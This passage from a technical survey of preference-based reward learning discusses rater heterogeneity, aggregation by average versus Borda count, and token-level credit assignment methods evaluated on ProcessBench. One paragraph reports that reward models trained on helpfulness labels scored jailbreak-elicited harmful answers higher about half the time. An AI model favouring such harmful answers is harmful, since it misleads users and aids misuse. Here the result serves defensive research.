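The combined choices also show an interaction between the parts that no individual rater has. 61 percent of raters prefer the figure with a caution to the figure alone. But when the alternative is an answer with neither part, raters choose the figure alone 88 percent of the time and the figure with a caution 86 percent of the time. An analyst testing whether raters add up the values of the parts would wrongly conclude that they don't.

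### Taste and scale

These raters differ in taste: the ratios between their part-worths differ. Raters can also differ in scale, with some choosing more noisily than others. Noise shrinks all of a rater's coefficients by the same factor, so two groups can have the same coefficient for a part and still differ in taste. Suppose experts' choices yield coefficients of 2 for the figure and 1 for the caution, while crowd workers' choices yield 1 for both. The caution's coefficient is the same in both groups, but crowd workers value the caution twice as much, relative to the figure, as experts do.

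Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test in 1993 for whether two groups have different part-worths or only different amounts of noise in their choices. The analyst fits a logit model to each group separately, then fits a shared model with one set of part-worths and one extra number that multiplies all of them for the second group. If the shared model fits about as well as the separate ones, the groups may differ only in noise.

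Differences in scale can distort a pooled model even when raters have identical tastes. Suppose the figure and the caution have coefficients of 4 and 2 for half the raters, and 1 and 0.5 for the rest. Everyone agrees that a figure is worth two cautions. In the combined choices, a response with the figure beats the same response without it 86 percent of the time, and a response with the caution beats the same response without it 75 percent of the time. The log odds are 1.79 and 1.11, so a figure seems to be worth only 1.6 cautions.

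Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, build scale into the reward model. They multiply the difference in reward between two answers by a factor that depends on the rater's characteristics, such as age or gender. Doubling this factor for everyone and halving all the rewards would not change the predicted choices, so they fix part of the factor in advance. The method can discount careless raters, and it allows a negative factor for raters who tend to pick the worse answer. But because all raters share one reward function, a negative factor for those who dislike cautions would also imply that they prefer wrong storage times.

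For any one person, strong preferences and consistent choices look the same in the data. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes a dispute over how much this matters. Some researchers argue that many apparent differences in taste are really differences in scale, where all of one person's part-worths are larger or smaller than another's by the same factor. The paper's model allows for both kinds of difference, but how it divides the variation between them depends on the shape the analyst assumes for each distribution.

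### Telling disagreement from error

Most preference datasets have one label per pair and don't use the rater's identity. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that such labels can't show why raters disagree. If a pair splits evenly, each rater may be wavering, half may always pick one answer and half the other, or nobody may have a preference but the form requires a choice. The labels look the same in all three cases, though a developer would want to respond differently to each.

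Asking the same rater twice helps measure lasting disagreement between raters. Saravanan and colleagues show that this disagreement equals twice the gap between how often two different raters disagree and how often one rater disagrees with their own earlier label. In the example, two randomly chosen raters disagree 48 percent of the time about whether a caution is better than nothing, while one rater asked twice gives different answers 24 percent of the time. If everyone valued the caution at 0.45, the same 61 percent would pick it, but both rates of disagreement would be 48 percent. The method assumes that raters don't remember their first answer.

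Saravanan and colleagues also recommend letting raters decline to choose, because repeats can't reveal when a rater was forced to choose between answers they consider equal. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise reports an argument for a third response option when the data come from hidden groups with different preferences. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues could identify the right response to disagreement with 512 ordinary labels per question and at most 64 of each additional kind. Chatbot developers usually collect far fewer labels for a pair.

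Shirali and colleagues need only two choices from each person, and the two can be on different prompts. They train a second model to predict how likely one person is to make both choices, and use it to estimate how much people's utilities vary.

### Borrowing from other people

Mixed logit models assume that each person's part-worths come from a population distribution, such as a bell curve. The analyst estimates the mean and spread of that distribution instead of a single set of part-worths. One common method works by simulation:

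1. Draw a set of part-worths from the current guess at the distribution.
2. Calculate the probability of each choice a person made if those were their part-worths, and multiply these probabilities together.
3. Repeat this for several hundred draws and average the results.
4. Do the same for everyone, then adjust the distribution to make the observed choices more likely.

The multiplication in the second step is important because a person keeps the same tastes from one choice to the next, so someone who rejected three cautions will probably reject a fourth.

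McFadden and Train, in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, prove that mixed logit models can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes, under mild conditions. But this requires the right distribution of part-worths across people, and a convenient one may be badly wrong. Suppose 60 percent of people value a feature at +0.5 and 40 percent value it at −2. A bell curve with the same mean (−0.5) and standard deviation (1.22) implies that only 34 percent of people like the feature.

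*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) applies mixed logit to language models. Direct Preference Optimization uses a fixed number, β, to set how sharply the predicted choice responds to a difference in reward. MixDPO instead draws β from a distribution learned during training. This improved aggregate performance by 11.2 points on the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia. On PRISM, it also widened the average gap in log probability between preferred and rejected answers across demographic groups.

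However, β is a scale and is always positive in MixDPO, so the model can represent people who hold the same preference with different strengths, but not people with opposite preferences. It also averages over β separately for each comparison, so it doesn't use information about which labels came from the same person.

A latent class model replaces the bell curve with a few groups, each with its own part-worths. The analyst estimates each person's probability of belonging to each group, re-estimates the groups' part-worths using those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps. In the 60/40 example, someone who rejects the feature once has a 61 percent chance of belonging to the group that dislikes it, and someone who rejects it three times in a row has an 89 percent chance. The model would recover the majority's preference correctly here, but the analyst has to choose the number of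 groups, and people within a group may still differ.

Hierarchical Bayes estimates each person's part-worths together with their distribution across the population. When a person has made few choices, their estimate stays close to the population average, and it moves away as they make more. Suppose the part-worth of a caution has a population mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, but one rater picks the answer with a caution in only a quarter of comparisons between otherwise equal answers.

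| Comparisons by this rater | Part-worth from their choices alone | Most probable part-worth, given the population |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.1 | 0.0 |
| 12 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| 40 | −1.1 | −0.9 |

Four comparisons are too few to determine whether this rater likes or dislikes cautions. Applied studies don't collect many more per person. The British commuters made ten choices each, and respondents in the survey of imaginary candidates made fifteen, spread over ten attributes. An analyst can improve the starting point for each person's estimate by using what is known about them, as *Extending the Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* does by adding people's characteristics to a Bayesian model. A nurse's estimate would then start from the average for nurses. But the estimate for someone with unusual tastes will still be too close to their group's average until they have made many choices.

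Recent personalized reward models borrow in a similar way. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a single model can infer a new person's reward function from a few of that person's choices. It assumes that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same known features, but that the weights differ from person to person. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes each item by a short list of hidden features learned from all users together, so it needs far fewer comparisons from each user.

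### When the average opposes the majority

Many developers want one reward for everyone, which means combining people who disagree. In the 60/40 example, the mean part-worth is −0.5, although most people like the feature. If these people choose according to the logit model, an answer with the feature is chosen over an otherwise equal one 42 percent of the time. If everyone became four times as consistent, it would be chosen 53 percent of the time. The part-worth in a pooled model would then change from negative to positive, although nobody's tastes had changed.

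The mean also depends on scale, because choices alone don't reveal whether someone has stronger preferences or chooses with less noise. The people with a part-worth of −2 might dislike the feature only as much as the others like it, but choose with a quarter of the noise. On the others' scale, their part-worth would be −0.5, and the mean would be +0.1.

Political scientists have debated a similar problem with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which averages an attribute's effect on the chance of being chosen. Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, object that researchers often treat a positive AMCE as proof that most people prefer an attribute. They prove that it can point the opposite way, even if every respondent is rational. Kosuke Imai (2020), in *Conjoint Controversy*, reproduces an example of theirs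 with five voters:

| Voters | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Republican man | Republican woman | Democratic man | Democratic woman |
| Two | Democratic woman | Republican woman | Democratic man | Republican man |

Three of the five voters prefer a man to a woman of the same party, but they care more about party than gender. The other two prefer women and care more about gender than party. If all four candidates are equally likely to appear and voters split evenly between identical candidates, women win 52.5 percent of the votes and men win 47.5 percent. The AMCE is therefore 5 percentage points in favor of women.

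Abramson and colleagues also give a method for bounding the share of people who prefer an attribute, but the bounds can be wide. When an attribute has two equally likely levels, one person's effect can't exceed 50 percentage points. An AMCE of 5 points therefore means that somewhere between 10 and 100 percent of people prefer the attribute.

Bansak and colleagues reply that the AMCE measures an attribute's average effect on a candidate's vote share, whatever voters' preferences are, as long as the respondents and profiles resemble the election of interest. In a review of 82 articles on voting, they found that 87 percent studied vote shares or the equivalent for individual voters. They also defend taking the strength of preferences into account. Most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate if all else were equal, but hardly anyone would vote on that basis. Counting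 the voters who prefer a right-handed candidate would make handedness look important, whereas its AMCE would be close to zero.

Both sides are right about the five voters. In the four possible contests between a man and a woman, the woman gets 55 percent of the vote on average, because everyone prefers the Republican woman to the Democratic man. Yet the man wins the other three contests by three votes to two. Predicting who will win therefore requires a different calculation from predicting vote shares. Bansak and colleagues think that a suitable model can estimate an attribute's effect on winning. But they think a conjoint survey of typical size can't feasibly be used to estimate the share of voters who prefer an attribute, because each person makes too few choices.

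A chatbot developer has a reason to use something like the AMCE to predict how often users will pick an answer. Such a measure is less suitable for deciding whether to include a feature that most users mildly like and a few find harmful.

### Borda counts in reward learning

The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how many others it beats on each ballot. Abramson and colleagues showed that the AMCE aggregates preferences as the Borda count does when all profiles are equally likely. Bansak and colleagues extended the result to other distributions of profiles.

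Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, found the same rule in reward learning. They study hidden context, meaning anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. If every pair of responses is equally common and the model can give each response any score, the learned scores rank each response by its Borda count, which here is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative.

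An additive model can't assign each response an arbitrary score, but for each part, its best fit still reproduces the observed number of wins for responses with the part over responses without it. The pooled part-worths are therefore the values that reproduce these win counts, and they may not be the averages of people's part-worths.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model learns to give this information a low score, although it matters a great deal to the students who need it. The Borda count and average utility give the same ranking if the differences between raters act like random noise with the same distribution for every response. But in general, they prove, no method can always recover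 the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

The Borda count also depends on which alternatives raters see. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups and three responses:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

The second response has the highest average utility, and the third has the lowest. If the third makes up 2 percent of the alternatives, the second also has the highest Borda count. At 4 percent, the first overtakes it, even though nobody's tastes have changed. To see how often this could happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities for 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared as an alternative could alter the Borda ranking for 20 percent of the questions.

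Hidden context can also make a reward model less safe. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the helpfulness and harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness labels gave the harmful answer the higher score 52 percent of the time. The rate was 4 percent for the model trained only on harmlessness labels and 25 percent for the model trained on both.

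Their remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each response and judge the response by a score near the bottom of that distribution. This lowered the rate for the combined data to 13 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 percent. Because the labels are anonymous, the spread of each distribution includes raters' errors as well as their disagreements, and the method penalizes both. This makes sense for avoiding harm, but it would also penalize an answer that a minority badly needs.

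Shirali and colleagues instead try to recover the average utility. In one experiment, they invented three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on one random user's label per pair agreed with the average utility in 89.6 percent of test cases. Agreement rose to 93.9 percent when they repeatedly sampled a label from each type until all three matched, then trained on that label. Doing this with real people would require knowing everyone's type and collecting many more labels. If there is enough data, they suggest fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores.

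### Individual rewards for spans

A dense reward for each individual would require much more data. A rater who compares ten pairs of ten-sentence answers gives only ten labels for 200 sentences. Even if the same attribute were the only difference in every pair, ten labels would determine its part-worth only to within about 1.2 points.

Hierarchical models can use information from other raters only if those raters have judged the same parts. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) describes a method that counts how often each item wins and loses in each user's comparisons, then groups users with similar counts. This works for films or products that many people compare, but sentences recur so rarely that two raters' counts would cover almost none of the same sentences.

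A developer could describe sentences by features, so that one rater's choices help estimate another's preferences even when the two have seen different cautions. But raters may differ in how much they care about each feature, and these differences may be correlated. With 4,096 features, fully describing this variation takes about 8.4 million variances and covariances. In practice, the developer would have to assume that raters differ in only a few ways, such as how much they value cautions, warmth and length, and share the rest of the reward. The model might then learn that one rater dislikes cautions in general, but its score for any particular sentence would come mostly from other raters' choices.

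Potential shaping can also make raters seem to disagree when they don't. Suppose two raters give the same total to every answer about chicken. A model could assign the sentence "If it smells fine, it is still safe" a negative reward for one rater and a positive reward for the other. The raters would seem to disagree about food safety, although they make the same choices with the same probabilities. A developer can prevent this by requiring both raters to have the same potential at every point in a response, but can't tell from the labels whether that requirement is correct.

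## How do current methods split one verdict over a response, and do they mark the right parts?

Many sets of token rewards fit the same choices between whole responses, so a method that outputs only one set needs an extra rule to choose it. Researchers have tried four main rules: averaging the rewards of segments, comparing a language model's probabilities before and after training, dividing up a finished score, and tracking how a forecast of the score changes as the text goes on.

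An invented example can show how the results differ. Suppose a chatbot's answers about chicken always have three sentences:

- The first gives the correct storage time, worth 2 points, or a wrong one, worth 0.
- The second is always "Use a sealed container", worth 0.
- The third is either "If it smells fine, it is still safe", worth −1, or "It also reheats well", worth 0.

Before training, the chatbot makes each choice independently and picks each option half the time. A developer has enough labels to know the scores of all four possible answers. The answer with the correct storage time and the bad advice about smell scores 1, and the developer wants to divide that point among its sentences.

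### Averaging the rewards of segments

Yin and colleagues cut each response into segments using the entropy of a language model's next-token predictions. Entropy is near zero when the model puts almost all its probability on one token and high when it spreads the probability over many. A token starts a new segment whenever the entropy exceeds a cutoff, which is 1.75 in the main experiments. After "bristlecone", for instance, a model will give "pines" a high probability, so the two words stay together. The starting model makes all the cuts once, before reward training begins.

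A neural network then gives each segment a reward r, based on the segment and everything before it. The composition rule is an average:

score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

The Bradley–Terry loss compares the scores of the two responses in a pair, so the labels affect the segment rewards only through these averages.

Yin and colleagues chose to average the phrases' scores after looking at examples from their data. In one, a user asks which trees live longest. The preferred response names bristlecone pines and gives their age as about 4,000 years, while the rejected one lists general influences such as soil and climate. The preferred response has better phrases on average, but the two are about equally long, so a sum would explain the choice just as well. They present the average as a choice for this dataset and write that other datasets may need a different rule.

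In the chicken example, rewards of 6, 0 and −3 fit the developer's data. Every answer has three sentences, so if each reward is triple the sentence's worth, the average reward equals the answer's true score. But rewards of 0, 0 and 3 have the same average, and the network could score the other three answers so that they still fit the data. Only the network's tendency to give similar segments similar rewards favors the sensible first set over the second.

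### Comparing probabilities before and after training

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that although Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fits no separate reward model, the language model it trains defines a reward for every token:

reward = β · ln(probability after training / probability before training)

β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. A token has a positive reward if training made it more likely at that position. DPO's composition rule is to sum the token rewards, and it fits this sum to the labels with the Bradley–Terry formula.

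If β is 1, ideal training in the chicken example raises the probability of the correct storage time from 0.50 to 0.88 and lowers that of the bad advice from 0.50 to 0.27. The three sentences then have rewards of 0.57, 0 and −0.62. They add up to −0.05, which is 1.05 below the true score. This gap is the same for every answer to the prompt, so the predicted choices are correct.

Unlike the average, this rule leaves no freedom. Once the scores of whole responses and the starting model are fixed, only one set of log-ratios fits. But the formula makes that selection, and the raters have no say in it. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the log-ratio equals the underlying reward plus a change in potential, so it is a kind of advantage. If the whole reward comes at the end, the potential of an unfinished text is

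β · ln(average of e^(final score / β))

where the average is over the ways the starting model might continue. This is an optimistic forecast, because good continuations count for more than bad ones. Before the chatbot writes anything, the forecast already includes 1.43 of the 2 points for the storage time. Getting it right therefore earns only the remaining 0.57, less than the bad advice loses, even though raters care twice as much about the storage time.

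A slightly negative reward is also easy to misread, since it may mark an ordinary token that became less likely because training favored an alternative. Rafailov and colleagues show that the average log-ratio is never positive over text from the starting model. For example, the starting model writes the correct and wrong storage times equally often, and their rewards are 0.57 and −1.43, so the average is −0.43.

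Later methods in this family add assumptions about which tokens matter. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, apply the Bradley–Terry model to single tokens. They treat a label as a noisy sign that, for example, the winner's tenth token, given its first nine, is better than the loser's tenth token, given its own first nine. A correction allows for the different preceding text, but if the winner opens with a greeting and the loser with the correct storage time, the label still counts in favor of the greeting. Jiang (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, has another language model edit the undesired tokens of the losing response, using the winner as a guide. Training on the original and edited versions then emphasizes the tokens that differ, so the edits determine which parts are treated as faulty.

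### Dividing up a finished score

Other methods divide an ordinary reward model's score for the complete response among the response's parts. In 2024, Alex Chan and colleagues proposed Attention-Based Credit (ABC), which uses the reward model's attention weights. These weights determine how much information the model draws from each earlier token when it processes a later one. As Nikulkov describes it, ABC takes the weights from the last token, where the model produces its score, and gives every token a share of the score in proportion to its weight. This needs no additional training, but Chen and colleagues warn that attention may not reliably reflect what a token contributed to the score.

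Their own method, S2T-RLHF, finds out how the score responds to changes in each sentence:

1. Replace the sentence with several alternatives, and record how the reward model's score and the network's internal representation of the sentence change.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the change in score from the change in representation. Its coefficients form the sentence's influence vector, v.
3. Combine the influence vectors of all the sentences into a shared direction, h = b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + …, where the weights b are positive.
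4. Let u be the product v · h for each sentence, and adjust the weights until b times u equals 1 for every sentence.
5. Give each sentence the fraction u / (u₁ + u₂ + …) of the response's score.

The fourth step comes from Nash bargaining, a theory of how to divide a joint gain. Chen and colleagues use it because it produces smooth shares and keeps important sentences from getting too little. They write that another rule with similar properties could replace it. A small network, which learns while the policy is training, then divides each sentence's reward among its tokens, again in positive shares.

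If the influence vectors are at right angles to one another, u is the length of v. Length has no sign, so a sentence that lowers the score by 1 gets as large a share as one that raises it by 1. In the chicken example, influences of 2, 0 and −1 would give shares of two-thirds, zero and one-third, so the bad advice would get a third of a point.

During training, Chen and colleagues multiply each sentence's share by the difference between the response's score and the expected score. Suppose the policy has improved and its answers now average 1.5. The example answer is then half a point below average, and its sentences receive −0.33, 0 and −0.17. Any positive share of a negative amount is a penalty, so the correct storage time, which has twice the share of the bad advice, gets twice the penalty.

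### Tracking changes in a forecast

Nikulkov trains a reward model so that its score partway through a response predicts the final score. The reward for a token is the difference it makes to that prediction:

reward = predicted score after the token − predicted score before it

Training adds two penalties to the Bradley–Terry loss. The lookahead penalty is the squared difference between each intermediate score and the final one, with a weight of 0.01 in the main experiments. The smoothness penalty is the squared difference between neighboring scores, with a weight of 0.1. Training treats the later score in each difference as a fixed target, so the penalties only pull earlier scores towards later ones. Nikulkov proves that the best prediction under either penalty is the average final score given the text so far.

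In the chicken example, the average is 0.5 before the first sentence, because the chatbot is equally likely to end up with 2, 1, 0 or −1. It rises to 1.5 after the correct storage time, stays there after the sentence about the container, and falls to 1 after the bad advice. The changes are 1, 0 and −0.5. Nikulkov counts an empty response as zero, which gives the opening an extra 0.5.

### Five ways to score one answer

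The table shows these results together. I invented the attention weights and assumed that the last token attends mostly to the nearest sentence.

| Method | Correct storage time | Sealed container | Bad advice | Composition rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment rewards | 6 | 0 | −3 | Average is 1 |
| Log-ratio | 0.57 | 0 | −0.62 | Sum is 1, minus a constant for the prompt |
| Attention | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Sum is 1 |
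| Sentence shares | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | Sum is 1 |
| Change in forecast | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Sum is 1 |

All five rows are consistent with the raters' choices between whole answers, and the developer in this example has perfect data. Yet a writer using three of the methods to improve the answer would delete the bad advice, while a writer using the other two would keep it. The three methods that penalize the bad advice also differ in how much it matters. The value of the correct storage time is twice the penalty for the bad advice in the first row, slightly less than the penalty in the second, and three times the penalty in the last.

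### Predicting the winner halfway through

Nikulkov also ran the halfway test on log-ratio models. The test checks whether the response raters preferred already scores higher when both are half finished. The table compares the three types of reward model for five of the seven starting models, with accuracy on complete responses in brackets.

| Starting model | Ordinary | Log-ratio | With penalties |
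|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% (83.9%) | 73.6% (78.2%) | 63.5% (84.2%) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% (86.5%) | 75.3% (79.8%) | 57.6% (86.5%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% (90.3%) | 77.8% (83.0%) | 74.3% (90.4%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% (92.6%) | 79.8% (84.4%) | 84.7% (92.5%) |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% (93.5%) | 78.3% (82.6%) | 88.9% (93.6%) |

Ordinary models stay close to chance. Log-ratio models do best among the smallest models but hardly improve with size, and they are worse at judging complete responses at every size. The penalties work much better on large models than on small ones.

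A further experiment confirms that the penalties, not the labels, determine the intermediate scores. Nikulkov trained several versions of the Llama model on the same pairs, with smoothness as the only penalty. Raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 1 increased accuracy halfway through a response from 53.4 to 75.5 percent, while accuracy on complete responses fell from 92.6 to 91.9 percent. A developer who looked only at accuracy on complete responses would have little reason to choose one version over another.

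The halfway test measures how well a scorer predicts which response will be chosen, which is different from measuring what each part is worth. A greeting that only strong models use can help a scorer pass the test, even if raters don't care about greetings. And if the responses in each pair are identical until the last paragraph, a scorer that gives every sentence its exact worth will do no better than chance.

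The accuracy of the forecasts also depends on the dataset. Halfway through a response, the Llama model with penalties was 84.6 percent accurate on the dataset it was trained on, but only 58.0 percent accurate on HH-RLHF. Its accuracy on complete responses fell by a similar amount, from 92.1 to 62.6 percent, so the change of dataset did not affect the intermediate scores much more than the final ones.

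Nikulkov also checked whether the intermediate scores are averages of the final score. They become more accurate as the response goes on, as they should. But when an intermediate score is high, the final score tends to be higher still, so the forecasts are too cautious. The score also often jumps sharply at the end-of-response token. Nikulkov explains that until then, the text could still have continued with something right or wrong. The jump makes sense for a forecast, but it assigns much of the reward to a token with no content.

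Some hand-made examples show the same mixture of sensible and puzzling credit. When a user asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and the response has 10 in place of 8, the score falls sharply at the error, then partly recovers as the later numbers turn out to be correct. When a user asks for the capital of Italy and the response is "It is Rome", the score falls on the opening words and rises on "Rome". With "Rome, also known as The Eternal City", the score drops when the extra phrase begins and partly recovers once the phrase proves true. The later words get a positive reward because they remove a doubt that the earlier ones raised. This would be an odd value for the words themselves, since the model scores the plain answer "Rome" highest.

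### Finding the first wrong step

Mathematics allows a more direct test, because experts usually agree on where a solution goes wrong. ProcessBench contains step-by-step solutions to problems from school arithmetic to olympiad level. A model must find the first wrong step in each solution or recognize that there is none. Its score, F1, is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one. A model that recognizes 90 percent of the correct solutions but finds the first error in only 30 percent of the flawed ones scores 45, and a model that never reports an error scores zero.

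Nikulkov compared several of the methods with process reward models, which learn from labels on individual steps:

| Model | Size | Labels used in training | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 72B | Individual steps | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 7B | Individual steps | 73.5 |
| Forecast with penalties | 8B | Final answer right or wrong | 44.9 |
| Log-ratio | 8B | Final answer right or wrong | 43.2 |
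| RLHFlow, best version | 8B | Individual steps | 28.4 |
| Attention | 8B | Final answer right or wrong | 24.7 |
| Forecast with penalties | 8B | Preferences between whole responses | 23.7 |

The best model trained without step labels scores far below the best model trained with them. The latter is nine times larger, but size explains little of the gap, since its 7B version still scores 73.5. The starting models also differ, as Qwen2.5-Math specializes in mathematics and Llama doesn't. Step labels don't guarantee a better score either. RLHFlow's model learned from step labels and started from the same Llama model as the outcome-trained ones, yet it scored well below two of them.

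The comparison between forecasts and attention is unusually direct because attention-based credit needs no training of its own, so Nikulkov applied it to the same reward model. The score was 44.9 when rewards came from changes in the network's forecasts and 24.7 when they came from its attention. The network contained useful information about where the errors were, but its attention weights were a poor guide to it.

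The last row of the table is the most relevant to learning from human choices. The strongest result, 44.9, came from labels that recorded whether a final answer was correct, which is a much clearer signal than a preference, so it isn't evidence that preferences alone can locate errors. When Nikulkov trained the same type of model on preference pairs, it scored 23.7. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the preference pairs also covered general topics, while the other training set was all mathematics.

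The outcome-trained models also had some help from step labels. Nikulkov tried several formulas and thresholds for turning scores into judgments of right and wrong, and kept the ones that worked best on the school-arithmetic part of ProcessBench. That part was then included in the average. On the three harder parts, the forecasting model averages 36.9 and the log-ratio model 33.6, compared with 75.3 for the 72B model.

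A high score on ProcessBench would not show how much a wrong step matters to a rater. The benchmark tests only whether a method can find the first error, and it covers math, where one error usually ruins the result. It does not test for faults such as a condescending tone or an unnecessary caution.

### Do log-ratio rewards locate errors?

The first evidence that these methods mark the right parts came from a small demonstration. Rafailov and colleagues took a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and introduced two mistakes, changing the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. They then colored each token by its log-ratio under a DPO-trained model with 2.8 billion parameters. The wrong salary and position stood out, while the log-ratios of the other tokens barely changed. The researchers call this an early sign that needs testing on a larger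 scale.

The ProcessBench score of 43.2 provides some of that testing, at least for mathematics. But Nikulkov also reports a score of 42.8 for a version of the log-ratio model that uses only the trained model's probabilities, without the starting model's. On the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, this version beat the full log-ratio by 6 and 10 points. A model that is good at mathematics will assign a low probability to a wrong step whatever preferences it learned, so some of the apparent credit assignment may just be knowledge of the subject.

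The rewards also change during training. In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) report that earlier researchers found high log-ratios on punctuation and line breaks. They suspect this is a feature of early training, and found that the ranking of tokens by the size of their log-ratios changed considerably over a DPO run. Their method multiplies each log-ratio by a learned weight. In a run of that method, only 33.6 percent of the tokens whose weights were in the top fifth early on were still in the top fifth at the end, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance.

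Zhao and colleagues point out that the ranking becomes steadily more like the final one, but this would happen whatever the final ranking was, so it doesn't show that the final ranking is right. They also found that a token's log-ratio fluctuates most where the starting model's next-token predictions had high entropy, with a correlation of 0.86. These are the positions where a response makes one claim rather than another, such as giving a particular number of days, so the rewards are least stable at some of the points that matter most.

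Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found a more basic weakness in log-ratio models, which can fail when responses are reworded. They trained log-ratio models and ordinary reward models to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both types learned these preferences perfectly. On paraphrases of the same responses, the ordinary models were still right every time, but the log-ratio models were right only about 2 percent of the time. Guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time, so the log-ratio models consistently preferred the wrong side.

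This happens because a log-ratio depends on the probability of particular words. When training makes one wording more likely, it makes the alternatives less likely, and these are often paraphrases. Making a rejected wording less likely can therefore raise the reward of its paraphrases. An ordinary reward model instead computes its score from the network's internal representation of the response, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings.

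Razin and colleagues also tested a different explanation, that log-ratio models do worse because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. They trained models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding such a route is much harder than checking one. The log-ratio models identified correct routes in 99.3 percent of new cases, slightly more than the ordinary models, but could not produce any. A log-ratio model can therefore learn to recognize good responses without learning to write them.

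In more realistic tests with six language models, log-ratio models usually did worse than ordinary ones when the researchers paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish. They did as well or better when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics or code. These tests concern whole responses, but a log-ratio model's score for a response is the sum of its token rewards. If the model ranks two paraphrased responses in the wrong order, some of those token rewards must be wrong. A developer who used them to edit the chicken answer might find that "3–4 days" and "three to four days" had quite different rewards.

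### Methods judged by the policies they train

Several of these methods have had little or no direct testing of the rewards they assign to parts. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues measure whether training is stable and which model's answers an AI judge prefers, but not whether S2T-RLHF gives the most reward to the right sentences. Zhao and colleagues evaluate Se-DPO by how often judges prefer the trained model's answers on standard benchmarks. Nguyen and colleagues likewise report gains on instruction following, helpfulness, harmlessness and summarization.

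A better policy is a reasonable goal, but it doesn't confirm that the rewards mark the right parts. Potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so a method could credit the wrong sentence in every answer and still train a good policy. The gains might also come from another effect of the method, such as smaller or steadier updates.

Yin and colleagues also rely mainly on benchmarks, but they compare segment rewards with token rewards on two texts, colored by reward. In an explanation of Buddhism, the token model gives high rewards to fragments of words such as "Truths" and "meditation", while the segment model gives them to whole phrases. The other text explains earthquakes and then repeats its last sentence several times. The segment model gives the repetitions consistently low rewards, while the token model still gives some of their tokens high ones. The segment rewards are clearly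 easier to read in these two cases. However, Yin and colleagues don't compare the colors with any person's judgment of which phrases mattered, so the examples don't show how often the highlighted phrase decided a rater's choice.

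## Do rewards on parts improve training?

A dense reward can be useful in training even if it is wrong about what raters valued. The rewards r and r′ in the chicken example give the credit to different sentences, but a policy that fully maximized either one would write equally good answers. Training depends more on whether the rewards add up to the right totals on the answers the policy will write, and whether dividing up the totals helps the policy learn faster.

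### Learning step rewards from totals

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) study how much data it takes to learn step rewards from totals alone. In their setting, a task has H steps, and at each step an agent takes an action and earns a reward that depends only on that action and the current state. An existing policy has produced n complete runs, each labelled with its total reward, which lies between 0 and 1. The developer picks the candidate reward function whose step rewards, summed over each run, best match the recorded totals.

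They prove that for any new policy π, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|J_fit(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^1.5 · √(C · ln(N/δ) / n)

- J(π) is the policy's expected total under the true rewards, and J_fit(π) is its expected total under the fitted ones.
- N is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one.
- C is the state-action coverage. For every state and action, divide how often π reaches that state and takes that action by how often the old policy does. C is the largest of these ratios.
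- The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

Halving the error takes four times as many runs. If the number of steps doubles, the same guarantee takes eight times as many.

The important term is C. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, and the state records only the step number. The old policy picks each option half the time, and the new one picks the better option 90 percent of the time, so C is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The new policy makes ten good choices in a row 1.8^10 ≈ 357 times as often as the old one, and this ratio grows exponentially with the number of steps. The theorem shows that the ratio for single steps is enough to bound the data needed to learn from totals, as it is when the developer observes every step's reward. Having only totals therefore multiplies the data needed by at most some power of H. Many researchers had assumed that learning from totals would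 depend on the ratio for whole runs.

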